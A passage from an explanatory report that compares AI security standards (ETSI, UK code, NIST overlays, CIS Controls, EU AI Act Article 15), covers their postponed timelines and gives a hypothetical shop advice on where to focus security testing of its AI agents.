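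The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the postponement of the high-risk rules moved it to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made this change, cites the late preparation of technical standards. A provider can't assume that meeting the ETSI standard will satisfy Article 15.

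None of these documents varies its requirements with all five risk factors.

| Document | What changes the requirements | What is the same for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI standard and UK code | The organisation's role; extra duties for models offered to outsiders, poorly documented models and public training data | The 13 principles, with no shorter list for an isolated internal tool and no separate list for agents |
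| NIST overlays, as planned | The type of AI, with a volume for agents; whether the model is local or hosted; whether its data is proprietary or public | An existing security programme that meets NIST's "moderate" baseline |
| CIS Controls and AI guides | The organisation's resources, data and likely attackers; the technology each guide covers | The first 56 safeguards |
| Article 15 | The circumstances and risks of each high-risk system | The types of attack to consider |

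For now, ETSI's principles are probably the most practical checklist for the shop. But the standard doesn't set a number of trials or an acceptable success rate, so two organisations could conform to it with very different evidence. The shop can use its risk scores to decide where to test hardest. Its refund agent scored 3 for both personal data and autonomous action, so most of the testing budget should go to permission checks and payment limits. The personnel department should spend more of its budget on testing the model file and checking who can read the summaries.
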